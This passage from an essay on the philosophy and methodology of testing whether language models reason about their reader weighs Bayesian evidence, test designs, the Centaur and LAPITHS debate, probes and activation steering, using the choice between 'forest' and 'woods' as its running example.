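2. This model changes its words when the purpose changes.
3. So this model weighs the purpose of its words.

The premises can be true and the conclusion false, because a different kind of system could make the same change. Suppose a model writes "woods" in a bedtime story and "forest" in a report for a timber company. It may have considered what suits each reader. But children's stories and forestry reports are both common in training text and differ in wording, so a model that had only learned those patterns would also switch words. The argument would be valid if we added the premise that only a system that weighs purpose would change its words in this way, but learned associations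 make that premise doubtful.

The evidence from outputs fits more than one explanation and can't settle which is right, a problem philosophers call underdetermination. It can still favour one explanation if that explanation made the result more likely than the others did.

### How strongly a result favours an explanation

Bayes' rule shows how much a result should change the odds:

new odds = old odds × P(result | model weighs purpose) / P(result | learned association)

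The fraction is called the likelihood ratio. If both explanations predict the result about equally well, the ratio is close to 1 and the odds hardly change.

The bedtime story and the timber report are familiar contexts. For an unfamiliar one, suppose hikers are lost among trees beside a road, and a model has to write a one-line message to a rescue team. According to the prompt, the team searches east of the road if the message contains "woods" and west of it otherwise. The prompt gives no instruction about wording. A writer who considers the team will use "woods" if the hikers are east of the road and avoid it if they are west. In two more versions, "forest" sends the team east instead. A model that always wrote "woods", always repeated the word from the prompt or always avoided that word would be right in only two of the four versions.

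The figures below are invented. A model passes the familiar test if it switches words between the two readers, and the unfamiliar test if it chooses well in all four versions.

| | Familiar test | Unfamiliar test |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of passing if the model weighs purpose | 0.95 | 0.80 |
| Chance of passing if it uses learned associations | 0.90 | 0.20 |
| Likelihood ratio for a pass | 1.06 | 4 |
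| Probability that it weighs purpose, starting from 50%, after a pass | 51% | 80% |
| The same probability after a failure | 33% | 20% |

With these figures, one pass on the unfamiliar test provides about as much evidence as 26 passes on familiar ones, but only if those 26 are independent. Items built from one template are not independent, because a model that has learned the pattern for one has probably learned it for all.

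The 0.20 is the figure most open to dispute. If learned associations transfer well to new situations, it could be 0.70, which would lower the ratio to 1.14, and a pass would then raise the probability only to 53%. Anyone who favours learned association therefore needs to say in advance what it could not produce. If they explain every success by supposing that some similar text exists, no result can count against their view. Those who favour reasoning likewise need to say in advance which failures would count against theirs.

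The calculation also assumes that only one of the two explanations is correct, but a model could rely on associations in familiar contexts and compare words in unfamiliar ones. A pass on the rescue message would then be good evidence of how the model interpreted that message, without showing much about how it interprets the bedtime story.

### What each kind of test can rule out

Researchers have several ways to make a result more informative, and each has its own weakness.

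| Method | What it can rule out | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal pairs | Overall frequency, and any other influence that is equal in both items | The detail that changes may have familiar associations of its own |
| Novel items | Recall of a particular text | An item that looks new may be a small variation on a common one |
| Fitting a cognitive model | Explanations that predict the choices less well | Different procedures can predict the same choices |
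| Error patterns | Explanations that predict other errors | Training on human text can reproduce human errors |
| Changes of answer format | A habit of answering "yes" or choosing option 1 | Each format makes demands unrelated to the ability under test |
| Probabilities compared with prompted answers | The assumption that either measure can replace the other | A disagreement doesn't show which measure is right |

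Minimal pairs and novel items work best together. The rescue messages are minimal pairs, because only the code word or the side of the road changes, and they are probably also new. There is no agreed point at which an item becomes new enough. *Deflating Deflationism* (Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues, 2025) discusses this problem for false-belief tasks, in which the solver has to work out what someone who lacks a piece of information will believe. A model that had seen the original task might pass a version with only the characters' names changed, even if it had no wider ability, so a very different scenario is a better test. People also do better on problems with a familiar form, so it would be unfair to demand that a model succeed without any relevant precedent. Where the training corpus is public, researchers can at least search it for close matches.

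Errors are informative when the two explanations predict different ones. If a model considers what the reader needs, its occasional errors should mostly be words that would help the reader about as much as the right word. A model that follows overall frequency should instead err towards the more common word, however little it helps the reader. If nearly all of a model's mistakes in the rescue messages were the word "woods", that would point to frequency, even if the model were usually right.

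### Probabilities and prompted answers

A model often gives one of two options a higher probability but picks the other when asked to choose, as earlier sections described for scalar implicatures and grammar.

To answer a prompt, a model must also interpret the question, compare the options and match its choice to a label such as "1" or "2". An error at any of these steps may produce a poor answer. The model may answer well because its training data included advice about usage, which it may not follow when it writes.

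Probabilities have problems too. Some words are more common or have more tokens than others, which affects their probability whatever the reader needs. Measuring the change between two contexts removes much of this:

shift = log [P(forest | context 1) / P(woods | context 1)] − log [P(forest | context 2) / P(woods | context 2)]

Any influence that multiplies the odds by the same amount in both contexts cancels out. In the earlier example, the odds of "forest" doubled when a small wood came into view, a shift of log 2, or 0.69. Researchers can calculate the same shift for prompted answers, averaged over both orders of the options. If both measures shift in the same direction, the answer format is an unlikely cause. If only the probabilities shift, the context affects what the model writes but not its stated judgement. In that case, the probabilities are more direct evidence of how the model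 chooses its words.

The probability that a model will use a particular final word is harder to measure when the model writes a chain of thought first. That probability depends on the chain, so researchers have to average over many chains.

### Estimating depth of reasoning from choices

Fitting a cognitive model can test whether a speaker considers the listener and also estimate how many steps of reasoning the speaker takes. Jacob, Gupta and Andreas (2023), in *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets*, developed a method for estimating the number of steps. It applies to anytime algorithms, procedures that can stop after any number of steps and still give an answer. For example, a chess player can choose a move after looking two moves ahead or five.

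Researchers usually model imperfect choices by adding noise, as the rationality parameter λ does in the RSA model. With noise, people make more mistakes when the options are closer in value, but not when the best option is harder to find. Jacob and colleagues describe someone in a maze who prefers an orange star to a blue one but goes to the blue one when the route to the orange star is harder to find, though not any longer. A limit on how far ahead the person searches can explain this change, but noise cannot.

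Their method treats the number of steps, the inference budget, as unknown. It calculates how probable each choice would be after each number of steps, then finds the mix of budgets that best predicts the observed choices:

P(choice) = sum over budgets b of P(b) × P(choice | b steps)

In an anytime algorithm, each step builds on the previous one, so calculating the result after ten steps also gives the results after each of the first nine. This makes the method fast enough to use on large collections of choices.

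RSA qualifies because a speaker can reason about a listener who reasons about a simpler speaker, and so on. The speaker's choices reveal the depth of this reasoning only in some scenes. In the earlier scene with a large wood and a small one, suppose that "forest" and "woods" come to mind equally readily. If λ is 1, a speaker who considers only the literal listener says "forest" for the large wood two-thirds of the time. With the same λ, a deeper speaker, who knows that a listener will reason about why the speaker said "woods", says "forest" 80% of the time. But the first speaker would also say it 80% of the time if λ were 2, so even thousands of choices in this scene could not distinguish deeper reasoning from a higher λ.

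A scene with a blue square, a blue circle and a green square can distinguish between speakers who reason at different depths. Suppose the target is the blue square and the speaker may say only "blue", "square" or "circle". "Blue" and "square" each fit two objects, so a speaker who considers only a literal listener picks them equally often, whatever the value of λ (how strongly the speaker favours informative words). A speaker who reasons one level deeper takes into account that someone who meant the circle would probably have said "circle", which makes "blue" the better clue. With λ at 1, this speaker says "blue" 64% of the time. A preference for "blue" would therefore be evidence of deeper reasoning, unless people favour the word for another reason, such as its frequency.

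Jacob and colleagues first tested the method on simulated agents that searched a maze to depths of 1, 2, 5, 10 and 20. The method recovered these depths almost perfectly and predicted 44% of the agents' next moves, compared with 20% for the noise model. This was an ideal case, because the agents used the procedure that the method assumed.

They then studied human players in a reference game with 46,994 rounds. The speaker described one of three colours, and the listener had to pick it. The speaker might call a colour "blue" that most people would call purple if another of the three was also purple. The inferred budgets were plausible. Speakers seemed to reason about the listener only when the colours were hardest to tell apart, and those in the least successful pairs seemed not to do so at all.

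The accuracy of the predictions supports this account much less. A model with no reasoning about the other player identified the target from the speaker's description 83.3% of the time. Estimating a separate budget for each skill level raised this to 84.0%, while estimating one for each difficulty level lowered it to 82.7%. The noise model scored 83.9% and 83.5%, respectively. A deeper model may also fit skilled pairs better simply because those pairs give clearer descriptions. The budgets describe how the players' choices differ without establishing that the players went through these steps.

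The results for chess are more convincing because the rules of each game limit how long players can think. The method inferred more search in games that allowed more time, as it should if it measures thinking. It also inferred more search for stronger players and for players facing stronger opponents. Even so, it predicted only 44.2% of moves, compared with 43.6% to 43.8% for the rival model.

These experiments suggest that to estimate depth reliably, a researcher needs a good idea of the procedure and the person's goal, and must test choices for which different depths predict different results. Ideally, the researcher also has some independent sign of how much thinking took place.

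Jacob and colleagues did not test language models. Without a chain of thought, a standard language model runs the same number of layers for every token, so a greater inferred depth would mean only that its choices resemble those of a deeper reasoner. A chain of thought is closer to an anytime algorithm, because researchers can stop it early and ask for an answer, as they did in the study of "some". They would still have to check that the written steps correspond to steps of reasoning about the listener.

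### Why failure is ambiguous too

Linguists distinguish competence, what a system knows or can do, from performance, what it does on a particular occasion. Someone who knows the rules of grammar can still make mistakes when tired or distracted. A failed test is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks an ability if something else could have caused the failure.

Language models are known for miscounting the letter "r" in "strawberry". Grzankowski and colleagues point out that a model may receive the word as the tokens "str", "aw" and "berry", with no direct access to the letters. They compare the mistake to a problem of perception. A model could fail to shorten "mathematics" for a similar reason.

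People also make predictable mistakes on tasks they are able to do. Asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, many answer "two" without noticing that the story is about Noah. They can check a name, but the question triggers a familiar answer before they do. Grzankowski and colleagues see a parallel in how language models handle an old riddle. A father dies in a car crash, and the surgeon about to operate on the man's son says, "that boy is my son!" The expected answer is that the surgeon is the boy's mother. Models have still given this answer when the riddle was changed so that the mother died in the crash. If the parallel holds, this mistake does not justify some commentators' conclusion that models only repeat text.

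A single failure may be an accident, but failures across many different tasks are hard to explain if the model has the ability being tested. Blaming a failure on something other than missing ability is more credible when the explanation leads to a prediction. For example, if a model miscounts the letters in "strawberry" because of how the word is split into tokens, it should do better when the letters are separated by spaces. The claim that a model has an ability but never shows it under any conditions gives no prediction to test.

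Researchers also need to decide which departures from human behaviour matter, which Grzankowski and colleagues call the specificity problem. People often feel uncomfortable when evidence contradicts their beliefs, but it is unclear whether a system without this discomfort would lack beliefs. Similarly, a model that considers its reader but writes far more than a person would is using a different style, and it is debatable whether the extra words are evidence against pragmatic reasoning.

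### Centaur and the LAPITHS argument

The problem of inferring reasoning from success is clearest in models trained to imitate people. Researchers trained Centaur, a version of the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, on more than ten million human decisions from 160 psychology experiments. It predicts people's choices well, and its developers proposed it as a step towards a unified theory of human cognition.

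Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026) object to this interpretation in *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*. They describe an "ascription fallacy", in which someone concludes from a system's human-like results that it uses human-like mechanisms, and then explains its behaviour with theories about people. Centaur was trained to match human choices, so we would expect a close match however it works inside.

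Da Pelo and colleagues used a two-stage game from psychology to show that other systems could match people. A player picks one of two rockets, each of which flies to a particular planet 70% of the time and to another otherwise. The player then picks one of two aliens on that planet, who may hand over treasure. The chance of treasure changes slowly, so the player has to keep learning. The researchers gave five general-purpose language models a file about the game's rewards, without training them on human choices. They scored each model by the average of −log P(the person's choice), so lower is better.

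| System | Score |
|---|---|
| Centaur | 0.51 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.54 |
| GPT-4o and GPT-5.1 | 0.55 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.56 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.58 |
| Psychological model of learning | 0.61 |
| Llama 3.1 without Centaur's training | 0.63 |
| Tossing a coin | 0.69 |

A score of 0.51 corresponds to giving the person's actual choice a probability of about 60%, and 0.54 to about 58%. Da Pelo and colleagues conclude that a model can agree closely with people without Centaur's special training, let alone human-like cognition.

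The comparison was uneven because the file showed which choices would win treasure on the current trial, which a player can't know in advance. When the researchers removed this information, the score rose to 0.669 for Llama 4 Maverick and 0.688 for GPT-5.1, close to the score for tossing a coin. They also estimated these models' probabilities from repeated answers, but took Centaur's directly from its tokens. The experiment therefore doesn't show that ordinary language models can predict people as well as Centaur under equal conditions. It still illustrates the argument, because a system that can look up the winning choice comes close to Centaur's score without having to learn as people do.

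LAPITHS, their framework for judging such claims, combines these comparisons with a score for cognitive plausibility. Half of the score depends on whether the system works as theories of human cognition describe, a quarter on the range of tasks it can handle, and a quarter on how well it matches human performance. Centaur scored 0.17, 0.37 and 0.96 on the three parts, so its total was

0.5 × 0.17 + 0.25 × 0.37 + 0.25 × 0.96 = 0.42

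The 0.96 includes full marks for error patterns, because Centaur reproduced the human mix of careful planning and repeating choices that had been rewarded. It scored low on mechanism because the researchers judged that it has only one of four features of human learning in this game. It keeps information available between a choice and its result, but it doesn't adjust itself after each result, has no human-like limit on memory and doesn't explicitly calculate where each rocket is likely to go.

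The judgement about planning is questionable because Da Pelo and colleagues based it on Centaur's general design and did not search the network for a planning calculation. Their standard is also stricter than the question about near-synonyms requires, since a system with unlimited memory could still compare what "forest" and "woods" would convey to a reader. Their argument shows that matching human word choices isn't enough to establish a human-like process, but a model could still reason about its reader through a different process.

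### Whether learned association excludes reasoning

Some people argue that a language model only learned to predict the next token, so there is no need to suppose that it reasons. Grzankowski and colleagues call such arguments deflationary. They reply that these arguments succeed only if the explanation in terms of training is incompatible with the explanation in terms of reasoning and is also the better of the two.

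Prediction and reasoning probably don't usually compete as explanations of a model's output. A neuroscientist can explain why someone reached for a glass by describing nerve signals, without refuting the explanation that the person was thirsty. Similarly, a model could reason through the calculations that predict the next token. Prediction is the task, and reasoning is one possible way of doing it. For example, to complete "All men are mortal, Socrates is a man, therefore Socrates is", a model has to solve a small logical problem.

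Where the explanations compete, the simpler one is better only if it explains the behaviour equally well. "It predicts the next token" fits every possible output, so we can't use it to predict whether the model will pass the test with the rescue team. An explanation that names the relevant associations would be more informative and make the comparison fairer. Grzankowski and colleagues accept that some deflationary arguments are strong. For example, if a model claims to have conscious experiences, the many such claims in its training text may fully explain why. Their reply shows only that a model trained on text could have learned to reason, not that it has.

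Association and reasoning may not be separate kinds of process. *How LLMs Might Think* (Gottlieb, Kemp and Trager, 2026) describes the philosopher Cameron Buckner's view that inference is a "rarefied" form of association. Buckner's example is a group of lions that hunt giraffes. Most lions leave giraffes alone because a giraffe's kick can kill a lion, but these lions attack when a giraffe is stuck in a sandy riverbed. They have no explicit rule. They judge from experience that the situation resembles others in which an attack was safe, and Buckner considers this flexible judgement of similarity a simple inference.

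Other philosophers set a higher standard. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum hold that an inference follows a rule that applies to the form of a thought, whatever its content. A thinker moves from "if it is F, it is G" and "it is F" to "it is G", whether the subject is chairs or giraffes. Gottlieb and colleagues suggest that if language models think at all, they do so only by association. They distinguish inference from association by what can change a transition between thoughts, and claim that only methods that work on associations can change a language model's transitions.

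A model might pass the rescue test because the situation resembles others in which a word could mislead someone. Buckner's view could count this as inference, while Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum would ask whether the model follows a general rule. The definition of pragmatic reasoning used here requires the model to consider the purpose, the listener and the alternatives, but does not specify the kind of process. A learned sense of similarity could meet this definition if the similarity concerned what the words would do for the listener, and not only the surrounding words.

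### What companies withhold

Outsiders cannot run the best versions of these tests on many of the most capable models because, without the training corpus, they can't check whether an item is new. This applies even to some models whose weights are public, such as Llama 3.1. Da Pelo and colleagues note that its training data may already have included descriptions of the kinds of experiment used to test Centaur.

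Many companies also withhold token probabilities, so researchers have to estimate them by repeating the same prompt. Da Pelo and colleagues collected 150 answers for each decision, which is enough to measure a large effect but not a small one. In the earlier example where "woods" was thirty times as frequent as "forest", a purposeful speaker's use of "forest" rose only from about 3% to 6%. A researcher would need roughly 750 answers in each scene to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. A researcher with access to the probabilities would need only one calculation per scene.

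Some companies show users only a summary of a model's chain of thought, so researchers can't cut the chain short or change a step to see whether the answer changes. A summary can also leave out a reason or make the chain look more orderly than it was, so it is even weaker evidence of the model's reasoning than the full text.

### Evidence from inside a model

When the weights are public, researchers can examine the numbers inside the network while it processes a text. *Representation in large language models* (Yetman, 2025) gives four conditions that together are sufficient for an internal state to represent something. The state must carry information about that thing, and the system must be able to use the information. Using it must enable behaviour that still succeeds when minor details change, and the state must help cause that behaviour. A map of Toronto meets these conditions for someone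 who uses it to find their way. The map also carries information about the ink available at the printing works, but it doesn't represent the ink, because that information doesn't affect how the person travels.

If a model chooses words using an internal state that represents the reader's expertise, that state would differ between specialists and children, however the prompt described them. If researchers changed the state from "specialist" to "child" without changing the prompt, the model's wording should change to suit a child.

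Many studies use a probe, a simple formula trained to predict some fact from a model's internal numbers. This establishes only that the information is present. In *Behaviour Is an Incomplete Measure of Reasoning Development*, Lam-Muir (2026) used probes on a very small model that learned to follow chains of relations in an artificial world. Before the model could answer a question correctly, a probe identified the right answer 5.6% of the time, compared with 2.5% for chance and 4.8% for guessing from the frequency of the answers. Lam-Muir warns that a model may not use information that a probe can find.

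Resemblance to the human brain is also weak evidence. Centaur's developers reported that its internal states predicted brain activity better after training. Da Pelo and colleagues asked general-purpose models to write down likely activity levels for 14 brain regions during the rocket game. The pattern across regions correlated with real recordings at 0.86 to 0.93, although the magnitudes were often wrong. The prompt included an example of such a pattern, so the models may largely have copied it. These correlations are not comparable with Centaur's scores, but they show how easily a high correlation can arise.

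Activation steering, which changes a model's internal numbers in a chosen direction, can provide causal evidence. In *Continuous Interpretive Steering for Scalar Diversity*, Cho (2026) used it to study the difference between strong implicatures, such as "not all" from "some", and weak ones, such as "not beautiful" from "pretty". The study covered 121 word pairs and four open models (Llama 3, Qwen2, Gemma 2 and OLMo). Each item had three sentences, for example "Some pets prefer to sleep in the sun" and the same sentence with "All" and with "Not all".

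Cho recorded the model's internal numbers for each sentence and subtracted those for "All" from those for "Not all". This gave a direction v, which Cho added to the numbers h for the "Some" sentence:

h′ = h + αv

α sets the strength of the push. Cho counted the reading as pragmatic if h′ was more similar to "Not all" than to "All".

Without steering, pragmatic readings were rare. Steering every pair equally made them much more common but did not preserve the original order of the pairs. The rank correlation between preferences before and after steering was between −0.02 and 0.05 in the four models. Cho then sorted the pairs into five grades by how much they imply and steered the higher grades more strongly, which raised the correlation to between 0.27 and 0.39. Cho concludes that the models' internal states contain information about how strong each implicature is.

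The experiment gives only limited support for this. Adding the difference between "Not all" and "All" to a sentence tends to make it more similar to "Not all", whether or not the model understands implicatures. Much of that difference may be the word "not". Part of the result also follows from the graded pushes, because the pairs that were supposed to shift most received the strongest push. Weaker pushes may preserve more of the original order simply because they change less.

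Cho also changed the model's internal states only after extracting them, so the changes could not affect what the model wrote. The study measured similarity between those states, not how the model would interpret or use a sentence. A stronger test would change the states by the same moderate amount for every pair while the model was answering, and check whether its answers about "some" changed before its answers about "pretty".

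Even that would not show that the model compares "some" with "all". Researchers could test for this comparison by suppressing the model's internal representation of "all". In the earlier RSA calculation, the probability of "not all" fell from 0.75 to 0.5 when "all" was no longer available to the speaker. If a model reasons in this way, suppressing "all" should weaken the inference from "some" to "not all", while suppressing an unrelated word should not. A direct association between "some" and "not all" might survive the suppression. The test would need care because the answer contains the word "all", but the same approach could work for "forest" and "woods". If the model chooses "forest" because "woods" would mislead the reader, suppressing its representation of the reader should make "woods" more likely again.
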